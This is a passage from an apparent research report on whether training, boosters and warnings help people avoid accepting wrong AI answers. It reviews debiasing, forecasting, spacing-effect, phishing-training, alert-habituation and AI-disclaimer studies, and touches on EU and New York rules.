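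Sellier and colleagues also argue that the effect lasted. Of the students who had played the game up to 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played it 43 to 52 days earlier, and the difference was not significant. But the second group had only 57 members. They chose to race less often than untrained students by nine percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15, so this result on its own doesn't show that any effect remained after six weeks. The paper is stronger evidence that the training transfers within the first days than that the transfer lasts.

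Students picked their own training dates, so more careful students may have signed up earlier. The trained group scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though the game might have raised their scores. The effect remained when the researchers adjusted for these scores and for grades. It was also at least as large among students who had played within three days of the case, before or after. These students probably differed less in how keen they were to sign up early.

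Blanket caution is harder to rule out. Trained students were more likely to choose the best solution, which PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* presents as evidence that the training did not make them overcorrect. But the best solution was also the cautious one, so a game that simply made people more reluctant to take risks would have produced the same result. Trained students were also less confident in their decisions, whichever option they chose. Their written reasons do suggest a more specific change, as they contained less one-sided reasoning in favour of racing. A second case, in which the data favoured racing and the story favoured withdrawal, would have shown whether the training had only made students more cautious.

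Korteling and colleagues raise a different objection. They suspect that people learn a trick, such as looking for evidence against a hypothesis, without becoming better thinkers in general. They may well be right, but a trick that people use in an unrelated class without being reminded is still valuable. An employer would be happy if staff learned one reliable habit, such as opening the source behind every AI claim.

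### Forecasting accuracy over a year

Training also improved judgement in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. A university team called the Good Judgment Project asked volunteers 100 to 150 questions a year about the probability of events such as a Russian missile test. The team randomly assigned people to receive either no training or a module of up to an hour. The module taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened and to adjust that figure as news came in.

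The tournaments measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. For a question with two possible outcomes, the score is:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)² + [(1 − *p*) − (1 − *o*)]² = 2(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability of the event, and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

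Blanket caution can reduce a count of wrong answers, but it improves this score only if the forecaster was overconfident. Suppose someone gives ten events an 80% chance each. If eight of them happen, the average score is 0.32, and saying 50% every time would have worsened it to 0.5. If only five happen, the 80% forecasts average 0.68, and 50% would have been better.

Trained forecasters scored 10% to 11% better than untrained forecasters in the first year, 12% better in the second, 6% better in the third and 7% better in the fourth. Mellers (2014) reports that probability training improved calibration and resolution in the first two years. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't. This is close to discernment, so the training did more than lower people's confidence.

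Trained forecasters were ahead at the start of each tournament and still ahead at its end, about eight to ten months later. This is the best evidence from a randomised experiment that a short lesson can improve judgement for most of a year. The questions covered many subjects, so people had to apply the rules to events that the training had not mentioned. But the forecasters did the same task throughout, so the result doesn't show whether training would still help after a change of task like the paralegal's.

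The tournaments don't measure how well people retain a lesson they don't use, because forecasters kept practising and could see their scores and their rank within their group. In the fourth year, whenever trained forecasters explained a forecast, they could also tick boxes to show which of the taught principles they had used, which kept reminding them of the lesson. The analysis included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year. These were volunteers with an unusual interest in forecasting, and in the later years about two thirds had some graduate education.

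### Practice, feedback and continued scoring

Teaching people to recognise a bias does not necessarily stop them from showing it. In the first experiment by Morewedge and colleagues, scores on a test of knowledge about biases rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 among people who watched the training video, and from 36 to 59 among those who played the training game. But bias itself fell by only 19% among viewers, compared with 46% among players, so judging the training by a knowledge quiz would have favoured the less effective course.

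Morewedge and colleagues favour the explanation that the game worked better than the video because it gave players practice and personal feedback. They acknowledge that they don't know exactly why, since the game also lasted twice as long and differed from the video in many ways. Experiments that varied only the feedback have found little effect. Korteling and colleagues describe a study of another game in which players learned just as much without explicit feedback on their biases as with it. In a further study, delaying the feedback made no difference. Players in both studies still practised making decisions, so practice may matter more than feedback.

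Adding explanation to practice can still help the effects last. In an experiment by Lee and others, also in the review, people learned about two biases from slides, a game or both. After four weeks, the combination had kept its effect, while the effects of the slides alone and the game alone had shrunk significantly. The long university course also combined explanation with practice, which may be one reason its effects lasted, though students had a whole semester to practise as well.

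Tests right after training may not show which version's effects will last longer. In one study from the review, playing a game twice was no better than playing it once when people were tested the same day, but it was better 12 weeks later. In another, a second session helped at first, but its advantage was gone after eight weeks. A company that chose between two AI courses by testing staff as soon as they finished could pick the one whose effects fade sooner.

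Courses also appear more successful when the test resembles the training. The largest effects come from tests with the same kinds of questions as the training, while the unannounced business case produced a smaller, less certain effect. Aczel and colleagues suggest that people remember the surface details of an example better than the principle behind it. They cite research in which management students who compared several negotiations were nearly three times as likely to use the principle in a real negotiation as students who only read the cases. For AI users, this would mean comparing an invented citation with a wrong spreadsheet total and working out what would have exposed each, instead of studying ten invented citations in a row.

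The effect of continued scoring is harder to assess because every group received scores. Scoring therefore can't explain why trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones. People who had taken part in an earlier tournament were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, which suggests that experience and scores alone taught them little. Scoring may have helped trained forecasters retain what they had learned, but nobody knows how quickly their advantage would have faded without it.

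### What AI training shares with the successes

Some training on AI reliance already lets people practise and see the results, as in the French workshop on prompts and the exercises with a failing automated aid. The text that Estonian students read about ChatGPT's mistakes gave them nothing to practise, much like the lecture in the Hungarian experiment.

All of these courses involved far less practice after the first session than the successful debiasing training did. The critical thinking students returned to the same rules for a semester, and the forecasters applied theirs for most of a year.

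Feedback on results is also of limited use if people don't learn how they could have spotted the error. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, most students still followed an assistant after learning that it had misled them four times. In the debiasing game and the critical thinking class, people learned that they had made a mistake and saw the reasoning that would have avoided it.

Forecasters find out whether they were right when a question closes on a known date, but users of AI assistants often never learn whether an answer was correct. According to the University of Queensland release, people tend to remember only the times they were correct, and proper feedback could make them more accurate. An employer could supply some of this feedback through short quizzes in which staff estimate how likely each AI answer is to be right and then see their Brier scores. The forecasting results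 make this worth trying, but no known experiment has tested whether it keeps people from accepting wrong AI answers in their own work.

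## How far apart boosters should be

Employers and schools can repeat training before its effect fades, but they have to decide when. A booster the day after a course mostly repeats what people still remember, while waiting a year may leave them with little protection for months. The inoculation experiments can't show which interval works best, because all their boosters came about eight or nine days after the first lesson.

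Research on memory for facts gives the most precise answer. If people need to remember a lesson for six months, the best time to repeat it is about three weeks to a month after they first learn it. Workplace training to spot phishing emails is closer to what AI users face, because employees have to notice a problem while doing other work, but the results conflict. In some studies, people were still better at spotting phishing four or five months after a course. In the largest experiments, training barely changed how often they clicked on phishing links, or backfired.

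### The spacing effect

People remember more if they spread their study over time than if they do it all at once. Psychologists call this the spacing effect and have studied it since the 19th century. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) combined 317 experiments on it. Few of these help with planning a course, because only a handful tested people more than a week after their last session.

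Several of the same researchers then ran a much longer experiment, reported in *Spacing Effects in Learning* (Cepeda, Vul and colleagues, 2008). They taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts online, such as that Norway eats more spicy Mexican food than any other European country. In the first session, people answered questions until they had got every fact right once. In the second, they answered each question twice more and saw the correct answer each time.

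The gap between these sessions ranged from about three minutes to 105 days, and the final test came 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after the second session. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 26 combinations of gap and test delay. Everyone answered the same number of questions in the second session, so people with longer gaps did not get extra practice.

At every delay, memory improved as the gap grew, up to a point, and then declined. The table shows the researchers' estimates, based on the gaps they tested, of the best gap for recalling an answer and for recognising it among five options. The last column compares the best gap they tested with two sessions held back to back.

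| Delay before the final test | Best gap for recall | Share of the delay | Best gap for recognition | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% | 1.6 days | 10% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 23% | 7 days | 59% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 17% | 10 days | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% | 25 days | 77% |

The longer people need to remember something, the longer they should wait before repeating it, but the best gap grows much more slowly than the time they need to remember it. Repeating a lesson after a fifth of that time works fairly well for a month. For a year, the best gap was about four weeks, while the same rule would give ten.

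One theory that fits these results is that the second session helps by making people retrieve what they learned in the first. Soon after the first session, retrieval takes little effort and adds little. After a very long gap, people have forgotten so much that they have to learn it again from the start.

### A lesson to remember for six months

Cepeda and colleagues did not include a six-month delay in this experiment, but they fitted a formula to their results that covers it:

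recall = *A* × (1 + 0.011*t*)^(−*R*)

*A* = 0.76 + 0.24 × e^(−0.017*g*)

*R* = 1 + 0.092 × [ln(*g* + 1) − 3.453]²

Here *g* is the gap between the two sessions and *t* is the delay before the test, both in days. *A* is the share of facts that people can recall right after the second session, and *R* describes how fast they forget them afterwards. A longer gap lowers *A* because people have forgotten more by the time they return. But lengthening the gap, up to about a month, also slows later forgetting, so the best gap balances these two effects.

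For a delay of 180 days, the formula gives a best gap of about 21 days, with 31% of the facts recalled. Recall is almost as high with a gap of a month (30%), but lower with a gap of one week (27%) or three months (24%). The exact date therefore matters little, and after a course on 1 September, a booster any time in the last week of that month would be close to ideal for a test in late March.

An earlier laboratory experiment by the same group supports this estimate. Its 150 participants had two sessions, separated by ten minutes to six months, and took a final test six months after the second. A gap of one month worked best. Shorter gaps were much worse and longer ones only slightly worse, so a late booster is still well worth holding.

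The formula is only an approximation. At 350 days, it predicts that people with the best gap will recall about five times as much as people who had both sessions on the same day, but the measured advantage was 77%. It also suggests that one well-timed booster isn't enough for material that people must know reliably, because they would forget about two thirds of the facts within six months. They would need more sessions, but the experiment had only two, so it can't show when a third should take place.

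### From remembering facts to checking answers

Three weeks is a reasonable first guess for a course on AI errors, but recalling trivia is easier than checking answers, partly because each question in the experiment prompted people to remember something. A wrong answer from an assistant doesn't prompt users to check it, so they have to think of doing so while they are busy with something else.

The laboratory experiment also used facts that people rarely come across in daily life, such as who invented snow golf, so participants had little chance to practise between sessions. AI users see answers from their assistant every day, and each time they either check or don't. By the time they get a booster three weeks later, they may have formed a firm habit of checking or of not checking.

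Cepeda and colleagues looked for the gap that produces the best memory on one later date, however much people forget in the meantime. But an employer cares about every wrong answer that staff accept before then. In the inoculation experiment with the climate text, about half of the effect was gone after eight days. If training against overreliance fades as quickly, a company that waits three weeks to give a booster might have better-prepared staff in March but more mistakes in September. It could reasonably choose an earlier booster, though not daily reminders, which people may learn to ignore.

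In the second session of the memory experiment, people answered questions and saw the right answers, so the results are weak evidence about a booster that only replays the original slides. The closest equivalent for AI users would be a quiz with both right and wrong AI answers. No known experiment has compared different gaps for this kind of practice, and the 2006 review covered only the recall of verbal material.

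### Reminders about phishing

*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) studied scheduled boosters at a German state surveying office. The office required its roughly 2,200 employees to attend a three- to four-hour tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security. Instructors showed example emails, asked the audience which were fake and explained the answers.

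The analysis covered 409 employees who volunteered for a test. Each saw screenshots of ten phishing and ten genuine emails and decided which were which. Different people took the test at each date, so earlier tests could not refresh their memory. Here *d′* measures how well they told phishing from genuine emails.

| Time since the tutorial | People tested | *d′* | Gain over staff tested beforehand |
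|---|---|---|---|
| Before it | 72 | 1.11 | – |
| Right after it | 35 | 2.13 | 1.02 |
| 4 months | 34 | 1.60 | 0.49 |
| 6 months | 37 | 1.45 | 0.34 (not significant) |
| 8 months | 54 | 1.39 | 0.28 (not significant) |
| 12 months, no booster | 36 | 1.55 | 0.44 (not significant) |

Employees did significantly better at four months than before the tutorial, but not at six. Reinheimer and colleagues conclude that the effect had worn off by then and recommend a reminder half a year after the tutorial. That may be sensible, but the data don't show that the effect disappeared. The gain was 0.49 at four months and 0.34 at six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval at six months runs from just below zero to about 0.76, so a large part of the benefit could have remained.

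Employees who had received no reminder scored almost as well after a year as those tested after four months. The later results suggest that people lose more than half of the gain within four months but keep roughly a third of it for much longer. However, the later tests included no untrained group, so news reports or conversations at work could account for some of the remaining gain.

After six months, the researchers gave other employees one of four boosters. Three covered the full phishing lesson, as a text, a video or two interactive example emails, and took most people seven to ten minutes. The fourth was a shorter text that took about three minutes. Right after the boosters, *d′* ranged from 1.56 to 1.80, below the 2.13 that followed the tutorial. Reinheimer and colleagues conclude that the short text contained too little information, because its result was not significant. But employees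 who read it scored 1.56, only slightly below the 1.61 of those who read the full text.

Six months later, *d′* was 1.77 among people who had watched the video and 1.96 among those who had used the interactive examples. Both groups did significantly better than staff had before the tutorial, so the researchers write that the boosters' effects last at least another six months. The surveying office decided to send boosters to all employees twice a year.

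That comparison counts whatever remained of the tutorial's effect as an effect of the boosters. Compared with the 1.55 of employees who had received no booster, the advantage was only 0.22 for the video and 0.41 for the interactive examples. The researchers could link both tests for just 17 people in the video group and 12 in the interactive group, so the margin of error is about twice the advantage. The results are consistent with a useful effect of boosters but can't establish one. They also can't show that six months is the right gap, because every booster came at the same time.

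Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, in *Phishing awareness and education*, tried to narrow down when a booster is needed by testing people five months after training. German university students took a 12-chapter online course that lasted about 108 minutes, and had to pass an exercise after each chapter. Their *d′* rose from 1.28 to 2.66 right after the course and was still 2.47 five months later, so they kept 86% of the gain.

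This is far more than the surveying office's employees kept, perhaps because of the compulsory exercises. But the researchers could analyse only 16 of the 46 students who started the study. These students judged the same screenshots all three times, and there was no untrained group, so familiarity with the screenshots may explain part of the result. Berens and colleagues recommend a reminder closer to six months than to four, although they did not test anyone at six months.

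The students also retained some skills better than others, which the average does not show. They learned to reject links to unrelated websites and still recognised all of these after five months. Their detection of addresses with small changes, such as "arnazon" for "amazon", rose from 46% to 71% and then fell to 42%. If lessons on AI errors fade as unevenly, a booster could focus on errors that take close attention to spot, such as one altered figure in a correct-looking table, and leave out those that people still catch.

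The students had become slightly more trusting by the fifth month. Between the last two tests, the share of phishing emails they caught fell from 90% to 85%, while the share of genuine emails they accepted rose from 91% to 94%. Berens and colleagues worry that the students were becoming overcautious again, but they misread their own measure of the threshold.

### Phishing emails during ordinary work

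Much larger studies have tested employees without telling them a test was under way. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed ten simulated phishing campaigns at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. Over eight months, more than 19,500 employees received one fake email a month. They knew such exercises took place, but not when. Anyone who clicked on the link in the email failed.

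All employees also had to complete online security training once a year. Because they had joined at different times, some had just finished it when a fake email arrived, while others had taken it many months earlier. People did not click more often as time passed since their training, as would be expected if it had worked and then faded. For every additional 30 days, the odds of clicking changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), a very slight fall. People who had taken the training more than a year earlier clicked about as often as those who had finished it within the past month.

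Ho and colleagues take this as evidence that the annual course offers little protection. That is the most natural reading, but the line would also be flat if the effect lasted or if it vanished within days. Everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group to compare against to tell which explanation is correct. The result does count against paying for a second course each year to renew the first, because there was no visible decline to reverse.

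The researchers could measure the effect of training after a click more directly, because the organisation had randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message when they clicked. The pages were either plain text or interactive exercises, and gave either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled the person. On average, employees assigned to training clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.

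The content of the email mattered much more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change in holiday policy. By the end of the eight months, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

The 1.7 points may understate what a training page does for someone who reads it. Employees saw a page only after clicking, so the average includes many who had never seen one. Most of those who did see one ignored it. More than half of the visits lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24% of cases. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who left one unfinished, but they chose to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with.

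Ho and colleagues describe an even longer experiment by Lain and others, in which employees of a large company received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. People who clicked saw a page of advice with a button to start an optional exercise. Employees who received this training later failed the simulations more often than an untrained control group.

The reason is unclear. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern at the healthcare organisation, where each plain-text page a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking in future. But only people who keep clicking can complete several pages, and adjusting for earlier failures may not fully correct for this. A later, smaller experiment by Lain and others found that training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning employees of consequences if they failed again. Much of a booster's benefit may therefore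 come from reminding people of the danger.

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report a much better outcome. They sent more than 13,000 fake emails over 12 months to about 1,300 employees at 20 companies with the same European owner. Anyone who clicked had to complete a short course before returning to work. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

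The study had no untrained group, and its emails varied in strength, from one that fooled 36% of its recipients to two that fooled nobody. A few weaker emails late in the year could have halved the rate even if employees had learned nothing. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday and not reading their email.

Tóth and colleagues also point out that about 70% of the people who clicked once never clicked again. Chance alone could explain this. Employees received about ten emails each and acted unsafely on 5.1% of them. If everyone had the same 5.1% chance each time and the training did nothing, 78% of those who clicked at all would click exactly once.

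More persuasively, new employees caused about a quarter of the failures during hiring periods, although they made up less than a tenth of the workforce. Their colleagues had received more training, but also knew better what a normal company email looks like. Two company-wide awareness sessions, in June and October, made no noticeable difference in the short term. The researchers did not compare different intervals and leave open how long the improvement would last if the exercises stopped.

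### Why the phishing studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. In the German studies, people knew they were looking for phishing, half of the emails were fake, and the screenshots showed the address behind each link. Reinheimer and colleagues call this a best case. In the Californian hospitals and clinics, people received a single fake among a month of ordinary messages, while they were working. Someone can still be able to recognise a fake five months after training but fail to use that skill when busy at work.

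The same problem would affect a follow-up test for AI users. A quiz that asks staff which AI answers are wrong measures whether they can find errors when they look for them. To learn whether they look without being prompted, an employer would have to place known errors among the answers staff receive in their normal work, and correct them before they do harm.

Click counts also don't show whether trained employees ignored or deleted genuine emails, and nobody recorded this separately. This is like measuring overreliance without underreliance. The low click rate in August shows that people can avoid every phishing email by not reading their messages. In the German tests, which included genuine emails, the tutorial and the online course improved people's ability to tell phishing from genuine emails rather than only making them more cautious.

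The studies also differ in who received the training and who took the test. At the surveying office, employees sat through several hours of instruction, and those who later volunteered for the test may have been more interested than their colleagues. The students who finished the online course had passed 12 exercises and came back after five months. Ho and colleagues counted everyone, including people who had closed the training page immediately. According to Ho and colleagues, recent research suggests that making training compulsory, as Tóth and colleagues did, doesn't make it more effective.

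Whether a course worked in the first place matters most for the timing of boosters, because no schedule can restore an effect that never existed. The German tutorial nearly doubled *d′*, so it made sense to ask when to renew it. It is uncertain whether the healthcare organisation's annual course changed behaviour at all. Both German studies found a significant improvement after four to five months, although Ho and colleagues write that earlier research, including these two studies, found no improvement remaining by then.

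An employer planning boosters for AI users should therefore first check whether the initial course reduces overreliance in ordinary work. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's mistakes accepted about as many wrong answers minutes later as those who had not. Repeating that text after three weeks or six months would probably achieve little.

### What EU law requires

Many European employers offer AI training partly because the law requires it. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally obliged companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy. An amending law softened this duty on 27 July 2026. These companies and organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

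They no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The duty is still binding. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), calls it an "obligation of means", a compromise between the voluntary version that EU governments wanted and the stricter one that the European Parliament preferred.

According to the explanatory text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), people should develop AI literacy "in a lifelong learning manner", which implies more than a single course. But the text sets no interval for repeating training and has no provision for employers to test what staff retain. An organisation could meet an obligation of this kind without knowing whether its staff still notice wrong answers a month after training.

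More specific advice may follow, because the same text calls for the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on the AI Act, to recommend common objectives for AI literacy. An official training interval is possible, since security standards already set them. Reinheimer and colleagues note that standards such as the one for payment-card data usually require training every 12 months, and argue that such intervals should be reconsidered. If the Board set an interval for AI literacy, it would have to do so without any study comparing different intervals.

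## Habituation: what repetition does to warnings and reminders

Reminders can appear far more often than boosters, and people can learn to stop noticing reminders. If this happens with warnings about AI errors, showing them more often could make each one less effective.

No known experiment has shown people the same AI disclaimer over several days and measured how much they relied on the AI. The claim that people habituate to AI disclaimers is therefore inferred from research on other messages, mainly security warnings and medical alerts. In the best of these studies, people heeded an unchanging warning much less after three weeks, but the decline was smaller when the warning's appearance kept changing.

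### Habituation, forgetting and reasoned disregard

Habituation is the weakening of a response as a stimulus is repeated, with at least partial recovery after a rest from the stimulus. People who move next to a railway line soon stop noticing the trains, but notice them again after a holiday. The recovery is often incomplete. Some of the decline can last for days or weeks, according to a standard list of the features of habituation quoted in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*.

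People can also ignore a warning because they have forgotten what it means or how to act on it. In reasoned disregard, they remember both but have found that the warning is usually irrelevant.

Suppose an accountant uses an assistant that shows the line "Check these figures" above every third answer, chosen at random. In the first week she checks most of the figures under the line, and after six weeks she checks hardly any. Her employer could find out why by changing one thing at a time:

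| Change | If she has habituated | If she has forgotten how to check | If she has decided the line is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks without the line | She checks more for a while | No improvement | Little change |
| Same words in a new colour and place | She checks more | She notices the line but checks badly | She looks once, then ignores it |
| A refresher on how to check | Little change | She checks more | Little change |
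| Same number of warnings, moved to answers that are probably wrong | Little change at first | Little change | She checks more once she finds real errors |

The second row relies on the fact that habituation is partly specific to the stimulus. As *Habituation as optimal filtering* explains, people and animals respond more strongly when the stimulus changes, and a new stimulus can revive the response to the old one. In practice the three causes can occur together, so the results may be less clear than in the table.

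### Attention to warnings over five days

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, looked for both signs of habituation in the same people. They recruited 16 people aged 19 to 29 at an American university, but a scanner fault reduced the sample to 15. Participants lay in a brain scanner at the same time each day for five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. In each session they saw 40 computer security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each message was.

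Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points in each warning on the first day and 7.4 by the fifth, a drop of 19%. Activity in the brain's visual areas also fell as warnings reappeared within a session. The researchers compared this with activity for pictures participants had never seen, so general tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

Attention recovered only partly overnight. The published estimates imply that people lost about 0.76 of these resting points over a warning's four appearances in a day and regained about 0.37, roughly half, by the next morning. The remaining loss accumulated over the week.

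Half of the warnings changed their appearance each time by gaining a symbol, turning red, jiggling or growing larger. Attention to these fell more slowly than attention to unchanging warnings, by about a third within a day and about a fifth over the week. It did not recover more overnight, so changing the design seems to slow the loss of attention rather than help people recover from it.

Few office workers see 160 security warnings in half an hour, and nothing happened to participants who ignored one. Paying less attention to a familiar warning also isn't necessarily a mistake, because people can recognise it at a glance and still follow it.

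### Obeying warnings over three weeks

Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment, on students' own phones, to test whether repetition also makes people obey warnings less. Every weekday for three weeks, participants visited an online app store, installed three of ten unfamiliar apps and ranked them. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told participants to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started.

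The researchers secretly ran the store and had made up the dangerous requests. Of 134 students, 102 took part long enough to be in the analysis. They saw about five permission screens a day, 37% of which contained a dangerous request. The screen always looked the same for 55 of the students, while the other 47 saw a different design each time, from a rotation of 16.

| Permission screen | Dangerous apps rejected at the start | Dangerous apps rejected after three weeks |
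|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

The changing design prevented about two thirds of the decline, or 21 of 32 percentage points. When the design stayed the same, the odds of rejecting a dangerous app fell by about 2.7% with each additional screen. That drop is hard to notice from one day to the next, but it added up over the roughly 70 screens participants saw in three weeks.

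Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because at the end participants still rated their concern about the dangerous requests at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for harmless ones. People were also more likely to reject a dangerous app after a break of at least a day, which suggests some recovery, although this was significant only on a one-sided test.

Reasoned disregard is harder to exclude. Nobody was harmed by installing a dangerous app, so students may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the same was true of the changing screens, which people continued to heed more often. This is a good argument that repeating the same screen caused much of the difference between the groups. It doesn't explain the 11-point decline with changing screens, which could be due to habituation, reasoned disregard or both.

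The experiment was also too short to show how long the advantage would last. If the odds of obeying the changing screens had kept falling at the same rate, they would have reached the same 55% after about seven weeks, but the decline might have leveled off before then.

The experiment's analysis covers only apps with dangerous requests, so it doesn't show whether changing screens also made people reject harmless apps more often. A flashing warning about AI errors could similarly reduce overreliance by making users more cautious about all AI answers, including correct ones.

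### Ignoring a warning on first sight

People can ignore a warning even the first time they see it because it looks like other messages they have learned to dismiss, an effect psychologists call generalisation. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) examined it in *The Fog of Warnings*, using two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment. They conclude that habituation to ordinary notifications can carry over to security warnings even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Designers can reduce the problem by making warnings look different from ordinary notifications or by requiring a different action to dismiss them.

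An earlier conference paper by Vance, Eargle and colleagues, also called *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), reports a separate experiment. The researchers paid 600 Americans to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, a notification showed their score, and they had to click "continue". For some people, a message that appeared to come from the Firefox browser replaced the first notification. Others saw this message after 14 notifications.

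The message was one of four. Two looked much like the score notification, and the other two looked quite different. The percentages below are calculated from the published odds.

| Browser message | Looks like the notification? | Accepted with no earlier notifications | Accepted after 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website wants your location | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| A website wants to install an add-on | Yes | 25% | 39% |
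| Save a program file | No | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | No | 13% | 8% |

Seeing 14 harmless notifications nearly doubled the share of people who gave away their location. The increase for the add-on was significant only on a one-sided test. To check whether tiredness explained the results, the researchers showed other participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a browser message. These participants dismissed the picture no faster after 14 notifications than after none.

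The evidence that appearance was the cause is weaker. The four messages differed in what they asked for as well as in how they looked, and people may be warier of an unknown program file whatever the message looks like. A stronger test would show the same request in two designs. The reaction-time results were also less clear, because people responded faster to the program-file message after 14 notifications (p = 0.021), although the paper describes this as no change.

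If the same thing happens in chat assistants, a new warning could have little effect even when it first appears. Assistants already surround their answers with small grey text, suggested questions and buttons, none of which users need to read. A warning in the same style might look like one more of these.

### Clinicians and repeated alerts

Hospitals and clinics have long dealt with warnings that people ignore. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York responded to reminders and alerts from their electronic records system over three and a half years. The system showed them nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and more than 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

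The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats.

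The researchers found little sign of habituation when they tested for it directly, even though this result resembles it. If clinicians had habituated to individual reminders, they should have accepted a new one often at first and then less often over time. Of six reminders introduced during the study, only one followed this pattern. It was about flu vaccination for older patients, many of whom had probably already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

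Ancker and colleagues therefore favour a different explanation, that clinicians get too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones. The data on repeats also fit the idea that clinicians have reasons for ignoring reminders. When clinicians dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed later repeats for that patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. Many of these decisions were probably correct, since a patient who declined a vaccine in March may decline it again in May. Whether clinicians dismiss an alert also depends on when it appears. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart with one specific goal and dismissing an alert about something else.

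However, the study doesn't rule out habituation. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general long before the new ones arrived. Their habituation would then have generalised to the new reminders, making responses low from the start, with little room for a later decline. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Embi and Leonard in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

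### What happens to AI disclaimers

Researchers who study AI disclaimers expect the same decline but haven't measured it. Bo and colleagues, whose disclaimer gave mixed results on first viewing, caution that a fixed message may stop working in long-term use. Todkar argues that people already overlook AI disclaimers. But each person in Todkar's survey rated only about ten texts in one session, so the ratings can't show that a disclaimer once had more influence.

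The closest experiment used warnings that varied with the reply. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude a browser extension in which a second AI model checked each reply for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. During the first week, the extension recorded problems without showing them. In the second week, it displayed a coloured label under each reply with either the number of problems or "No issues detected".

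Almost everyone (44 of 45) said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed much less. After a flagged reply, people asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot 10.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% when the flag was hidden, a difference that was not significant. They challenged or corrected the chatbot more often (6.2% against 2.4%) but asked for sources less often (3.1% against 5.0%). These figures cover only what people typed to the chatbot, so they exclude any checking done elsewhere.

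In the surveys, participants reported seeking other viewpoints less often while the labels were visible. Some explained they felt safer trusting unflagged replies. Two to three weeks after the study, 26 of the 45 said they now verified answers more than before it, but the researchers did not check this against their behavior. One person said that without the tool, "I sometimes don't think to check."

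The study can't show whether people habituated. The comparison averages a whole week of flags, so attention could have been high on the first day and low on the last. There was also no control group. Participants could earn up to $40 extra for rating the flags, so they had a reason to keep reading them that ordinary users wouldn't have.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign office workers to see no disclaimer, a fixed one or one that changes, and then record for several weeks how often the workers accept the assistant's right and wrong answers. Removing the disclaimer for a week and then bringing it back would show whether any lost effect recovers.

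### Laws that require chatbots to repeat a message

Some American states already require repeated messages in companion chatbots, which simulate a friendship or romance. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), New York requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

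The New York law took effect on 5 November 2025, and Mondaq's 2026 business guide, *State companion bot laws*, describes it as in force. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

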